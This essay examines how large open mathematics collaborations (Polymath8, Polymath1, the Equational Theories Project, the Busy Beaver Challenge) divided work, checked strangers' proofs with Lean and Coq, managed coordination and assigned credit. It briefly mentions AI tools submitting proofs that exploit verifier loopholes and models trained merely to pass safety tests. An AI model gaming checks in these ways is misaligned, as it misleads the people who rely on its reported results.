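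The techniques that Maynard bypassed later became useful again. They had always helped with larger clusters of primes, and Broughan's book *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* notes that overtaken ideas can still bring improvements when combined with other methods. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, did this for the bound on pairs of primes. The Bombieri-Vinogradov theorem covers every divisor up to a certain size, while Zhang's kind of estimate covers larger divisors, but only those of certain forms, such as those built from small primes. Polymath8 had found that, for pairs of primes, the drawback of this restriction outweighed the benefit of the extra range. Stadlmann combined the two and lowered the bound to 240, the width of the narrowest admissible tuple with 49 entries.

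Within days, AI companies lowered the bound on prime gaps further. In 韩's 2026 interview, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, the OpenAI researcher Su Weijie lists bounds of 212 from Axiom Math, 188 from Anthropic and 186 from his own work with the model GPT-6 Astra. The mathematician Romyar Sharifi then prompted the same model to write *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026).

### Sutherland's four reasons

Sutherland gave four reasons why the project had suited the Polymath format. The problem was famous, which made recruiting easy. It had a clear goal and a metric that showed small advances. It split naturally into more or less independent parts, so when progress slowed on one, it might speed up on another. And it had a leader, Tao, who could see the whole picture and was good at organising and motivating people. Sutherland did not claim that all four were necessary, only that they were sufficient in this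 case.

The project had all four conditions at once, so we can't tell from its success how much each contributed. Together they may not even have been sufficient. Zhang had written that his result was not optimal and had left the best possible value as an open problem, so everybody knew it could be improved. In May 2014 the problem was still famous, the number could still be lowered, and Tao was still in charge, but participants stopped because going below 246 seemed to require enormous amounts of computation. A known method that could still be improved was probably a fifth condition, and perhaps the one that determined when the project would end.

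### The same project without a number

In *Polymath proposal*, Tao (2013) gave the project two goals: to lower the bound, and to understand and clarify Zhang's argument. If he had proposed only the second, the same people could have formed the same five groups, because the division came from the structure of the proof.

Without a simple statistic to follow, the project would probably have found it harder to attract anyone. Tao had meant to return to other research, but kept coming back because ten minutes' work might bring a brief world record. Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate, compared following the posts to watching a spectator sport. Tao thought the project was lucky to have such a statistic and doubted that later projects would be as easy to follow.

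The bound also helped the groups decide what to work on. By the end of June, participants could tell that the Type II and III estimates were no longer limiting it, so they concentrated on Type I. Without this measure of progress, a specialist could have spent the summer perfecting an estimate that no longer mattered, unless someone who understood the whole proof intervened. A progress measure lets people work on parts of a problem with less knowledge of the rest, though it doesn't divide the problem for them.

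The real project offers a little evidence about the goal that had no numerical measure of progress. Tao says that "a couple of us" completed the collaborative reading of Zhang's paper in June, although many more people learned from his notes. Far more people joined the effort to lower the bound than completed the reading.

However, the amount a contribution took off the bound was a poor guide to its value. Early on, Mark Lewko remarked in passing that replacing one crude estimate would lower Zhang's bound by 6.6 million. Maynard's breakthrough lowered the bound by about 4,000. Su says that going from 188 to 186 took more work than all the earlier steps from 246. The focus on this bound also drew attention away from other questions. When Tao travelled, people asked him about the bound for two primes. Polymath8's bound for three primes close together was 398,130, and Lewulis has since reduced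 it to 31,140 with a better choice of weights and some help from language models, though that may have been out of reach in 2014.

*陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子* (梦晨, 2026) recounts a thought experiment that Tao proposed in September 2026, in which today's AI companies compete over prime gaps in 2005. They quickly push the bound into the low hundreds and move on, nobody digests their arguments, and the idea behind Maynard's sieve never reaches the textbooks. In reality it became a standard tool. Tao was warning about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. The thought experiment is not evidence that this would have happened, and OpenAI did publish a 38-page paper with its bound of 186. But Tao also recalled that people had begun racing to announce improvements in 2013, and that he proposed Polymath8 partly to turn the race into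 a collaboration.

Measuring progress by a single number is probably riskier in alignment research than in the collaborative work on prime gaps, though this is an inference from the mathematics. A smaller bound on prime gaps is a theorem, so participants could not lower the bound without learning something true. But a team that lowers a model's failure rate on a safety test may only have trained the model to pass that test.

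### Polymath1 had no parts to hand out

Organisers don't have to know how to divide a problem before they start. Polymath8's division emerged as participants read Zhang's proof. Polymath1's problem had no obvious parts, and participants had no purely combinatorial proof to take apart.

Participants there used a shared conversation instead of dividing the problem into parts. Everyone worked on the whole problem in small steps. Anyone who saw how to test the latest idea, connect it to a known result or show that it failed could take the next step, and nobody had to predict who that would be.

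When a group can't divide its problem, participants have to keep up with the discussion. Polymath1 averaged about 22 substantive comments a day, and anyone who skipped a few days could easily lose track. Polymath8 had around fifty comments a day at its peak, but someone looking for narrow tuples could ignore most of them. Emmanuel Kowalski, who joined Polymath8 as an expert on the Type III estimates, found it difficult to follow a free-for-all blog discussion closely for more than a few days. A group can still solve a problem it can't divide, but probably only with as many people as can follow the same conversation.

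## How contributions from strangers are checked

After a group divides a problem, somebody has to check that the pieces are right. In Polymath8, checking a single contribution took a lot of effort. The draft of the group's first paper ran to 163 pages, and no participant had needed to absorb the whole argument during the research. Wouter Castryck, who searched for tuples, admitted that he did not grasp every detail and found this "somewhat uncomfortable" as a coauthor.

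Emmanuel Kowalski felt he had to read the whole paper because the project formally listed him as a participant. In Polymath's retrospective, he recalls that he planned a quick review but ended up checking every line, including all the computations and numerical constants. He found one fairly minor mathematical mistake and the referees found a few more slips, which he considered an exceptionally small number. He warned that a similar paper might have serious problems if its authors wrote their sections very independently, did not fully master every part of the argument, and had no one like Tao to guide them.

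### Why trust limits size

Members of a five-person team form only ten pairs, so they can all learn whose calculations need a second look, whereas fifty people form 1,225 pairs, most of whom have never met. The Equational Theories Project had more than fifty contributors, and Bolan and colleagues describe how the usual cycle of discussing, writing and cross-checking breaks down at that size. The contributors lived in different time zones, used different tools, did not always share a mathematical vocabulary, and produced more material than any one of them could read. Yet mathematical societies expect a paper's coauthors to take joint responsibility for it.

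Polymath projects relied on human moderators to review contributions and fit them together. Bolan and colleagues argue that human moderation would clearly not have worked for their project, which had to settle more than twenty million mathematical statements.

### Twenty-two million small problems

Tao suggested an early version of the problem on social media in 2023, but nobody volunteered. He returned to it in September 2024, when he wanted a pilot project to test whether a large group could do new mathematics with a proof assistant.

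The problem is about magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ⋄, that combines any two elements, in order, into an element of the same set. The integers with subtraction are an example. A magma satisfies an equational law, such as the commutative law *x* ⋄ *y* = *y* ⋄ *x*, if the equation holds whichever elements replace its letters. Subtraction does not satisfy the commutative law.

One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, the law *x* = *x* ⋄ *y*, which the project numbered E4, implies *x* = *x* ⋄ (*y* ⋄ *x*), because E4 holds for any second element, including *y* ⋄ *x*.

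A single counterexample shows that one law does not imply another. For example, the associative law, (*x* ⋄ *y*) ⋄ *z* = *x* ⋄ (*y* ⋄ *z*), does not imply the commutative law. In a magma whose only elements are 0 and 1, and where *x* ⋄ *y* always equals *x*, both sides of the associative law equal *x*, but 0 ⋄ 1 is 0 and 1 ⋄ 0 is 1.

There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use the operation at most four times. Participants wanted to know, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second, which makes 22,028,942 questions (4,694 × 4,693). A person could answer many of them in about an hour with pen and paper, but no algorithm can answer every question of this kind.

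By 16 October 2024, only 362 of the answers were still unknown. These took until 14 April 2025, when the project reached its goal.

### How 600,000 results settle the rest

Lean checked 10,657 positive results, in which one law implies another, and 586,925 negative ones. The rest of the 22 million follow from these by simple reasoning. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. If A implies B but does not imply C, then B can't imply C either, because A would then imply it too. Each result also has a mirror image, in which every product *x* ⋄ *y* becomes *y* ⋄ *x*.

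A few proofs can settle many implications. The law *x* = *y* holds only in a magma with a single element, and every equation holds in such a magma. Participants found that 1,496 of the 4,694 laws are equivalent to this one, although most of them look nothing like it. Each of the 1,496 therefore implies all 4,694 laws, which accounts for 7,022,224 of the 8,178,279 true implications, counting each law as implying itself.

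A single counterexample can also refute many implications. A magma that satisfies 100 of the laws and violates 200 others refutes 20,000. Participants used computers to check all of the roughly 4.3 billion magmas with two to four elements, and 524 of these were enough to refute 13,632,566 of the 13,855,357 false implications. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible multiplication tables with five elements, too many to search, so participants had to find more selective methods.

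Perhaps two dozen of the false implications each needed its own delicate construction. The hardest task was to show that E1729, *x* = (*y* ⋄ *y*) ⋄ ((*y* ⋄ *x*) ⋄ *y*), does not imply E817, *x* = *x* ⋄ ((*x* ⋄ *x*) ⋄ (*x* ⋄ *x*)). This took several months, and several people helped write the Lean proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long.

### The last finite case

During the project, participants added a second goal of answering the same questions for finite magmas only. The answers can differ because some counterexamples depend on functions that can exist only on infinite sets. For example, adding 1 on the set 0, 1, 2 and so on never sends two numbers to the same place, but it doesn't reach 0. If a function from a finite set to itself never sends two elements to the same place, it must reach every element.

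By December 2024, the only open question about finite structures, apart from its mirror image, was whether E677, *x* = *y* ⋄ (*x* ⋄ ((*y* ⋄ *x*) ⋄ *y*)), implies E255, *x* = ((*x* ⋄ *x*) ⋄ *x*) ⋄ *x*. In *FINITE* (Tao, 2024), a thread he opened about the question on the Lean community's chat server, Tao wrote that participants knew very little about E677. They found an infinite counterexample but no finite one. A year later, Bolan and colleagues still listed the question as open and tentatively guessed that a finite counterexample existed. *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026), a follow-up study of related laws, also listed it as undetermined in March 2026.

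The guess was confirmed on 7 December 2026, when participants announced a finite magma with 377 elements that satisfies E677 but not E255. Within hours they had another with 197 elements. They found it using AI, according to *Finite-case Equational Theories Project complete!* (theHigherGeometer, 2026), after people had spent more than a year experimenting and building a library of examples.

The search took two years, but checking the result takes very little computation. E677 has two variables, so a computer only has to test it on 197 × 197, or 38,809, pairs of elements and then find one element for which E255 fails. The project's website has a tool that does this for any multiplication table a visitor enters. Nobody has to trust the person or program that found the table, or understand how it was found.

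### How a stranger's proof gets in

An infinite counterexample is much harder to check because nobody can write out its whole table. Participants often built such tables one entry at a time, following rules meant to ensure that no entry would break the law the table had to satisfy.

The law *x* = *y* ⋄ (*y* ⋄ (*x* ⋄ *y*)) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose *x* and *z* are different, but the table already gives *x* ⋄ *y* and *z* ⋄ *y* the same value, *w*. The law then requires *y* ⋄ (*y* ⋄ *w*) to equal both *x* and *z*, which is impossible. The builder therefore needs a rule against such coincidences, and must show that every later entry will obey it and all the other rules. Bolan and colleagues found human checking of these arguments "highly error-prone" because people easily overlooked special cases. Lean and automated theorem provers often exposed important gaps, some of which required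 major changes to the rules.

Contributors claimed a task, then submitted their Lean code as a proposed change to the project's shared files. Scripts automatically ran Lean on each submission. For efficiency, Lean can accept some statements as established without checking them, so the scripts also ran two programs that rechecked the proofs. One replayed them through Lean's kernel, and the other was a largely separate checker. The project accepted only a short list of axioms and banned shortcuts that rely on Lean's compiler instead of its kernel. This was partly a precaution against proofs that exploit loopholes, which an AI tool might submit.

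Human reviewers still looked at each submission before accepting it, but they could concentrate on the definitions and code quality because the kernel had checked the reasoning.

### Why the participants think it worked

Bolan and colleagues list eight factors that seemed to help, several of which describe the problem itself. It had a clear end point and a measure of progress, was easy to divide into parts, and required little advanced mathematics or experience with Lean. Its questions ranged from very easy to very hard, so a method that failed on the hardest ones could still settle others.

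The remaining factors concern how participants worked. They had one place for discussion, one repository and one formal language. They built tools for exploring the unfinished map of implications, and existing automated theorem provers worked with little adjustment. They also welcomed methods that nobody had planned to use.

Sutherland attributed Polymath8's success partly to the same two features, a measure of progress and independent pieces. But Tao chose the later problem because he expected it to have such features. Slides by Bolan and colleagues list the ones he looked for, including that people or machines could easily check each contribution. The later project therefore shows that the approach can work on a well-chosen problem, but it gives little idea of how many research problems are similar.

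### What Lean does not check

Since Lean can't detect a wrong definition, a mistyped law would have passed its checks. The risk was fairly low here because the basic definitions are simple. In an earlier project to formalize a proof of the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture, participants spent much of the first few days agreeing on how to express Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, in Lean.

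A larger gap is that Lean checked only 597,582 results, while separate programs work out the other 21.4 million or so, about 97 percent of the total. Putting every implication into Lean as its own theorem would have taken too long to compile. Bolan and colleagues say a single Lean theorem could in principle cover the whole map, but they had not written one. The steps not checked in Lean are so simple that a serious mistake seems unlikely, though Lean doesn't rule one out.

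Other bugs could waste people's time without making any theorem false. For example, a small error in a script might generate many bad conjectures for volunteers to pursue. The scripts that run Lean are unverified, so participants depend on testing and user reports to find errors in them.

Lean also doesn't detect unnecessary work. Participants developed their own theory of free magmas, the most general magmas one can build from a given set of letters, before realising that Lean's main mathematical library already included them. By then they didn't think rewriting their code was worthwhile.

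### The Busy Beaver Challenge

The participants in another open project, the Busy Beaver Challenge, made a lot of progress before they had a complete formal proof. They studied Turing machines, which are very simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. *S*(5) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine with five internal states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts.

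In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that no other machine runs longer before halting, one has to show that every other machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. With redundant cases left out, this meant checking 181,385,789 machines.

Two earlier attempts were hard to check. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev released a program that left only 43 machines unsolved, but it was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code. In 2008 Joachim Hertel reported that only 100 machines were left after he settled 900 by hand. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) note in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that neither Hertel's code nor the 900 proofs seem to be available. Without them, anyone who doubted his result would have had to redo the work.

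Tristan Stérin launched the open project in 2022. Its participants, some of them anonymous, wrote deciders, which are programs meant to determine whether machines of a certain kind halt. The project trusted a decider only if an independent contributor had reproduced it with matching results and somebody had written an ordinary mathematical proof that it was correct. These checks were practical because a single decider could settle millions of machines. One inference from this case is that a similar rule may suit alignment experiments better than a proof assistant would, since a second team can rerun an experiment but a proof assistant can't certify its result.

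In the spring of 2024 a contributor who goes by mxdys surprised the others with a full proof in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Most had thought that checking the whole list of machines in a proof assistant would take too much computation. The new proof made the old checks obsolete but incorporated almost all of the group's earlier work. It also covered thirteen machines that no decider could settle, and the argument for just one of these takes almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

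Blanchard and colleagues point out that a reader who trusts Coq has to check only the main statement and its definitions. These fit in a 121-line file that can be read without expertise in Coq. Specialists also reviewed the proof to check that it didn't exploit a bug in Coq itself.

The Busy Beaver Challenge's Coq proof enumerates the Turing machines, which guarantees that none was missed, while the Equational Theories Project relies on outside programs for its last step. But the Equational Theories Project used Lean from the beginning, so a newcomer's proof could count as soon as it passed the checks. Newcomers to the Busy Beaver Challenge had to wait until somebody else had reproduced their work.

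### How far this answers Kowalski

Formal checking addresses Kowalski's worry about sections that different people write independently. If one author proves a lemma only for large numbers and another applies it to all numbers, the second proof will not compile. Neither author has to master the other's section, and the group doesn't depend on a leader like Tao to notice the mismatch.

Formalizing a paper like Polymath8's would hardly have been practical in 2014. Gonthier's team had needed six years to formalize a 255-page proof. The effort required has since fallen sharply. The classification of finite simple groups is an extreme case of what Kowalski described. Its proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to produce a complete Lean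 proof of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Nobody has to read every line to trust the result, but someone has to confirm that the final statement describes the right groups.

AI agents can also be contributors whose work needs checking. In Araújo, Hůla and colleagues' *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra*, agents study semigroups, which are magmas that satisfy the associative law. For each of the 17,282 semigroups with at most six elements, they either give a finite list of laws from which all its other laws follow or prove that no such list exists. A referee agent rebuilds the proofs from their source files, and Lean's kernel checks the whole collection in a final audit. People choose the targets and approve the outcomes.

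None of this would fully remove Castryck's discomfort. With a formal proof, he could have been sure that the parts of Polymath8 he hadn't followed were correct, but he would still have had to study them to understand why.

### The same project without Lean

The search through small magmas in Tao's Equational Theories Project would have worked almost as well without a proof assistant. Two volunteers could have written separate programs to test the 524 tables and compared their results, much as the Busy Beaver participants did.

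The positive results would have been harder to check, but still manageable. When one law implies another, there is always a proof that turns one side of the second law into the other by repeated substitution, and a program much simpler than Lean can check it. Checking all 10,657 results by hand, at an hour each, would take one person more than five years of full-time work.

The infinite counterexamples would have caused the serious trouble, because experts would have had to check them by hand, and participants in the real project kept missing errors when they did this. A mistake can also spread to other entries. Suppose the group wrongly accepts that A does not imply C. If A implies 30 laws and 40 laws imply C, the group will conclude that none of the 30 implies any of the 40, so up to 1,200 entries could be wrong. Some mistakes would contradict a known proof and be found. The rest would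 tend to be on the hardest questions, where nobody had a second way to find the answer.

The group would probably still have filled in most of the map correctly, but it couldn't have been sure which difficult entries to trust. It would also have had a reason to turn strangers away, because every long argument from a newcomer would have taken an expert hours to check.

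## What coordination costs

Lean did most of the checking in the Equational Theories Project, but people still had to decide who would do what, keep one another informed and fit the results together. Coordination cost is the effort a group spends on assigning, summarising, combining and reviewing work, rather than doing it. The evidence comes mostly from participants' recollections and records of their online activity, so this effort is rarely measured in hours.

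### Why fifty people need a hub

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five people form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225. This increase makes it harder to keep everyone informed as well as to build trust. If every pair needed ten minutes a week to exchange news, each person would spend 40 minutes a week on this in the group of five and more than eight hours in the group of fifty. If everyone instead reports to one organiser, who sends out a summary, the group of fifty needs only 49 connections.

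Counting every pair of contributors exaggerates the problem for work that splits up well, because most pairs have little to discuss. If fifty people work in five groups of ten, only 225 of the 1,225 possible pairs are within a group. Bolan and colleagues point out that a contributor to the Equational Theories Project could work on a few implications with a single technique, without understanding or relying on anyone else's work.

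Coordinating through a hub takes more work than the model implies, though, because somebody has to write the summaries and everyone else has to read them. A public blog does part of this job without an organiser, since a participant can inform everybody with one post. But the amount of reading still grows with the number of pairs of participants. If fifty people each post one comment and read everyone else's, that makes 2,450 readings in total.

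Polymath projects relied heavily on organisers. *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice* (Pease, Martin and colleagues, 2020) classes them as "structured crowds", with clear divisions of labour and authority, even though Polymath1 had fewer than fifty active participants. Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) analysed data from Polymath1 and found that leadership was important to its success. Tao has said that the leader needn't be a famous mathematician, as long as they are prepared to do the work of keeping the discussion in order.

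### Keeping up with a blog

Participants in Polymath1 posted nearly 300 substantive comments in the first week, according to Nielsen's *Update on the polymath project*. By late March the total had passed 1,000, and the wiki had about 59 pages of content.

The blog showed comments in the order they arrived, regardless of topic. Barany found that this filled the discussion with summaries. Some reviewed the ideas so far at length, and others drew together a few remarks from different threads. Readers expected a comment to respond to the ones just before it or to the post at the top of the page, so anyone replying to something else had to explain what they were replying to.

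Participants also had to keep inventing conventions. Gowers numbered the comments so that people could refer back to them. When the single thread became unwieldy, he divided it after a poll and a discussion across at least three blog posts. To keep the comment numbers from clashing, he and Tao started each new thread at a different multiple of 100. Later, after another discussion and poll, Gowers let people reply directly to a comment. This made it easier to see which comments had attracted attention, but it put many replies out of chronological order. In Inverse's *Dream Teams*, Aniket Kittur describes the comment system as inefficient and the parallel threads as difficult to follow.

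Even typing mathematics took effort. The software once turned a "48" typed in brackets into an emoticon. Only a blog's owner could edit the comments on it, so other participants couldn't correct a formula by trial and error.

Barany concludes that managing all this took a "strikingly large expenditure of thought, energy, and text". Barany bases this judgement on reading the record and does not estimate what share of the total effort it was. Many of the main participants were experienced bloggers, so another group might have found the same tools more of a burden.

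Newcomers had to deal with the whole backlog at once. Nielsen thought they needed a way to join without reading the full discussion. His model was the public tree of analysis that Irina Krush maintained when Garry Kasparov played chess against a crowd on the internet. Gowers suggested afterwards that participants in a future project might have to write up all their useful insights on the wiki before opening another comment thread.

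By the time of Polymath8, it was customary to replace a long thread with a fresh post that summarised progress, but keeping up was still hard. In the retrospective by Polymath, Gergely Harcos, a professor at Central European University, recalls that his initial goal was to catch up and read everything, and that he found this challenging because he is slow and prefers to check every line. Philippe Michel, who helped to improve the Type III estimates, also needed time to get used to the continuous flow of comments.

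### Spotting the comments that matter

A summary is useful only if its author knows what to include. In Polymath1, Gowers and Tao largely solved this problem by commenting often on which ideas looked promising. Barany thinks that without them the participants would have relied more on the wiki. But Gowers and Tao also added to the reading, and one participant called it "awfully tough" to keep up with them. Readers couldn't safely skip comments from less active contributors either. Cranshaw and Kittur found that a small percentage of users wrote most of the content, but almost everyone contributed something highly influential.

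In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues tested whether people or programs could pick out the important comments. They first compared the Polymath discussions with the mini-polymaths, in which participants solved Olympiad problems. The two kinds of project had the same format, and dozens of people took part in both. The main difference was that mini-polymath participants knew their problem was solvable.

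Discussions in the Olympiad and research projects differed in ways that had little to do with the subject. Comments generally came faster in the Olympiad projects, but the quickest exchanges were in the research projects. Research comments stayed closer to the wording of the original problem and were more polite. When Kloumann and colleagues gave a program one comment of each kind, it identified the research comment more than 90 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Words such as "primes" helped identify some comments, but the program was still right almost 90 percent of the time when it ignored topical words and the two comments had the same author and similar lengths.

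It was harder to find the research comments that participants had marked as highlights. The programs did significantly better than simple baselines, and the best of them did about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics. Both the programs and the students had only limited success, but the students were not necessarily specialists in the problems under discussion, and an expert might have done better.

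The programs beat the baselines, so it can't be entirely true that people can recognise a breakthrough only in retrospect, a possibility Kloumann and colleagues had considered. Features of the comment itself were more informative than the preceding discussion or other people's reactions, so an organiser who simply promotes the comments with the most replies will probably miss some of the important ones.

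AI may eventually take over some of this work. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus* describes a project that uses AI to manage discussions, contribute ideas and verify proofs. However, Muckatira, Geneson and colleagues (2026) found in *CrowdMath* that language models from early 2026 were poor at judging what a contribution had achieved. They tested the models on discussions from a programme in which high-school students and undergraduates work on unsolved problems in a public forum. Experts had traced 164 results through these discussions and labelled the role of each post.

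Given four candidates for the next post in the conversation, six models chose the right one 83 to 88 percent of the time. The wrong candidates came from other discussions, though, and a program that only compared vocabulary was right 56 percent of the time.

The models did much worse at classifying posts by whether they completed a result, made partial progress, contained a serious error or pointed out somebody else's error. The most accurate model was right 39 percent of the time. Always answering that the post completed a result would have been right about 60 percent of the time.

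Most of the models tended to mistake finished results for partial progress. In 30 percent of these cases, their explanations showed that they had required the post to solve the whole original problem, when it only had to establish a self-contained finding. Clearer instructions might prevent some of these mistakes, and newer models would probably do better. But when the models failed to recognize a finished result, they called it erroneous 28 percent of the time, and more than half of those posts belonged to results that later appeared in peer-reviewed papers.

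Once a proof is finished, mathematicians can see which comments it needed. Conceptual alignment research often has no such end point, so, judging from the mathematical record, its organisers would probably find it even harder to tell which contributions mattered.

### Turning a discussion into a paper

Polymath1's write-up took much longer than the research because the argument was scattered across hundreds of comments, according to Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010).

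Combining results was often easier in Polymath8, where one group could hand another a single improved number. When János Pintz released a preprint with better constants, participants took only a day or two to go through it, correct some arithmetic errors and lower the bound.

After about three months of intense research, participants spent the next few months writing the paper. They worked on separate sections in a shared folder, coordinated through blog comments, and had to collate arguments from more than a dozen posts. The draft ran to 163 pages, about three times the length of Zhang's paper. They later cut it to 107 pages, after the referees had reported and the mathematics had advanced.

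Tao says that running the first phase took several months of his time. He set aside a long research project of his own as Polymath8 took up more of his attention, and he had mixed feelings about starting a second phase. Only part of those months went to coordination, because Tao was also doing much of the mathematics.

Working separately would also have had drawbacks. Kowalski cites Régis de la Bretèche's view that the project brought together many small improvements that would otherwise have appeared much more slowly, if at all. Michel says he and his colleagues would never have dared to publish their technical improvement alone, and would probably have forgotten it. Without the project, other mathematicians would also have had to find the separate papers and work out how to combine them.

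### Handing out the tasks

In Polymath1, people could contribute to whichever part of the discussion interested them. Formalizers have more reason to assign tasks, because two people who prove the same lemma in Lean may waste days of work.

When volunteers formalized the proof of the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets whose elements have unusually few different sums, Tao posted lists of outstanding tasks on the Lean community's chat server. Volunteers replied to claim tasks, and Tao added their names to the list, first come, first served, and removed the names of people who gave up. Claiming a task let volunteers take their time without worrying that somebody else would finish it first. Bolan and colleagues describe the organisers' side of this as "manual and time-consuming".

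The Equational Theories Project automated much of its coordination. Organisers posted each task on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code, and contributors claimed tasks by commenting under them. A script let only one person hold a task at a time. Other scripts updated a public dashboard as contributors claimed tasks, submitted code and had it accepted. Contributors could also give up a task, which made it available again. Organisers of other large projects, including the one to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, have since adopted the system.

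Participants also automated some of the reporting. Their website used data directly from the Lean code and updated with every change, so nobody had to keep a separate list of unsolved implications. The site's tool for testing finite magmas alerted visitors if a table settled an open question and gave instructions for submitting it.

The organisers still had to answer newcomers' questions, turn discussions into tasks, help people who were stuck and repair the scripts. The lead organiser kept a daily log during the busiest period, because reconstructing the project's history later from chat messages and code changes would have been tedious.

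Maintainers also reviewed the code, including the definitions, which Lean accepts without checking that they capture the intended mathematics. Even a correct proof might need changes. Lean's `simp` command simplifies an expression using whatever suitable rules it finds in the library, so a change to the library may change the result and break the next step of the proof. Where this could happen, maintainers had to make sure that contributors listed the exact rules they were using.

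Bolan and colleagues compare maintainers to the principal investigator and senior researchers in a large experiment. Maintainers need to understand the mathematics well enough to make technical decisions, but spend most of their time managing other people's work. They also need software skills, and it helps if they live in different time zones so that someone is usually awake when a script fails.

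Bolan and colleagues' main advice is to appoint these maintainers before a project begins. The Equational Theories Project created the role as it went along, and they say that too few maintainers early on can weaken review and allow poor design choices that are hard to undo. For example, participants put the whole initial list of equations into a single Lean file, which became excessively large. Experienced reviewers might also have noticed sooner that Lean's library already had a theory of free magmas.

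This advice comes from one project, and we don't know how much time earlier appointments would have saved. Organizers might also recruit a team for a project that nobody joins. But contributors build on early definitions, so correcting a bad one takes more work every week. That is a good reason to start with at least a small team and add maintainers if the project grows.

### Fifty hours of review a week

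Suppose fifty contributors each submit two items a week, and each item takes half an hour to review. That makes 100 items and 50 hours of review a week. If the reviewers have only 40 hours, they will fall behind by 20 items a week and have a backlog of 200 after ten weeks. The backlog would grow faster if the project added contributors without adding reviewers, or gave the same contributors tools that help them produce more. One person who used an AI system to draft twenty proofs a week would add ten hours to the reviewers' load.

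The weakest assumption here is that every item takes half an hour. A computer can check a finite magma almost instantly, whereas Kowalski went through the whole Polymath8 draft line by line. If 90 of the 100 items took five minutes each and the other ten took four hours each, the total would be 47.5 hours, almost the same as before. But 40 of those hours would go on ten difficult items that perhaps only two or three people can judge, so recruiting more reviewers for the easy items would hardly help.

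The calculation also treats reviewers and contributors as different people. In Polymath8, readers quickly pointed out typos and other small errors in Tao's notes, and Harcos thought of himself as an early referee. If all fifty contributors shared the work equally, each would review for only an hour a week. Sharing review works best for errors that any careful reader can find. For a new definition in Lean, the reviewer has to know what the mathematicians meant and how other people's proofs will use it, so the maintainers will probably still do most of that work.

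## Who gets the credit

Gergely Harcos spent part of Polymath8 checking other people's arguments, which is useful work but rarely earns authorship. Whether he got credit for it depends on the meaning of "credit", which mathematicians use for at least four things: authorship, a public record of who did what (even if the paper doesn't say), reputation among other mathematicians, and recognition from committees that hire people or award tenure (a permanent university post), which may or may not count such work.

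Two people who write a paper together usually both get a publication to list and a better reputation. In an open project, someone can have a full public record of their contributions and a better reputation but no publication to list.

### D.H.J. Polymath

Participants in Polymath1 published as D.H.J. Polymath, whose initials come from the density Hales-Jewett theorem. Their proof appeared in 2012 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The pseudonym saved the group from deciding whose names to list, but anyone who wanted to know what a particular person had contributed had to consult the blogs and wiki. That record is very detailed, with a name and date on every comment, but few hiring committees will read a thousand comments to assess one person's work.

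Later groups didn't always use the pseudonym. The bibliography in Polymath's retrospective lists the Polymath4 paper under the names of Tao, Ernest Croot and Harald Helfgott. The participants had intended to publish the retrospective under the name D.H.J. Polymath, but the journal asked for their real names and affiliations. This made little difference to who got credit, because the article is a collection of first-person recollections that already names the writer of each section.

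Even when a paper is published under a pseudonym, somebody has to decide who counts as an author. Pace Nielsen, an assistant professor at Brigham Young University (not Michael Nielsen, who wrote about Polymath1), points out that in other sciences the project manager often decides. Polymath projects had no such convention, so participants largely classified their own contributions. Pace Nielsen considered himself a coauthor of the second phase of Polymath8 but not a full participant in the first, when he mostly asked questions and pointed out minor corrections.

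Anyone could check a claim of credit against the blog, which probably discouraged people from exaggerating their contributions. The system did less to keep people from underrating their own work. Philippe Michel, a professor whose group had supplied a major improvement, often wondered whether he was contributing enough compared with the others.

### What a committee might count

Pace Nielsen did not yet have tenure when he joined the project, and he knew that his tenure file might not reflect the time he spent on it. Even if he was listed as a participant, he could not tell whether the committee or his colleagues would treat that as coauthorship, because there were too many levels of effort between making a few comments and being a full author. He was happy to give D.H.J. Polymath all the credit for the second phase, but he also wanted to "take ownership" of his part.

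James Maynard had no permanent post, and he thought hiring committees might give him little credit for the project because they would find it hard to judge his contribution. He accepted this because the project interested him and was closely tied to his earlier work, but he made a conscious effort to keep other projects going.

Maynard's credit also had some protection that most participants lacked, especially those whose best contribution was a comment in a thread, because he had a paper of his own. When he announced his bound of 600, he and the Polymath8 group agreed to publish separately before joining forces, so his main idea appeared under his own name. János Pintz likewise released his early improvements in his own preprint.

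Harcos, who was already a professor, had a better experience. Some of his colleagues thought nobody should devote much effort to a paper published under a pseudonym, but his participation got far more attention than he was used to. For a couple of months, the first thing people asked him about was the current record on prime gaps. Their questions show interest in the project, but they are only weak evidence that people thought more highly of Harcos's mathematics.

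None of the three reports what a committee decided. They were also writing for the retrospective of a successful project, which was unlikely to include anyone who had lost a job by taking part. Still, the experience did not put Pace Nielsen off, because a decade later he co-wrote the Equational Theories Project's paper.

### Mistakes in public

The attention that Harcos enjoyed also exposed his mistakes. He once posted several different proofs of an inequality he had conjectured, then found out that the inequality was false. The proofs are still on the blog. He doesn't regret them, because he thinks they honestly show how people do mathematics.

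Other participants found the exposure difficult at first. Michel describes a "vertiginous feeling" that any mathematician in the world could see a mistake and it would stay public forever. Andrew Sutherland more than once wished he could retract something obviously wrong, but he got used to it, partly because everyone else was in the same position. Pace Nielsen was surprised when many mathematicians told him they were impressed with his bravery, because he hadn't realised how many people were reading. He advises anyone thinking of joining such a project to consider the possible embarrassment first.

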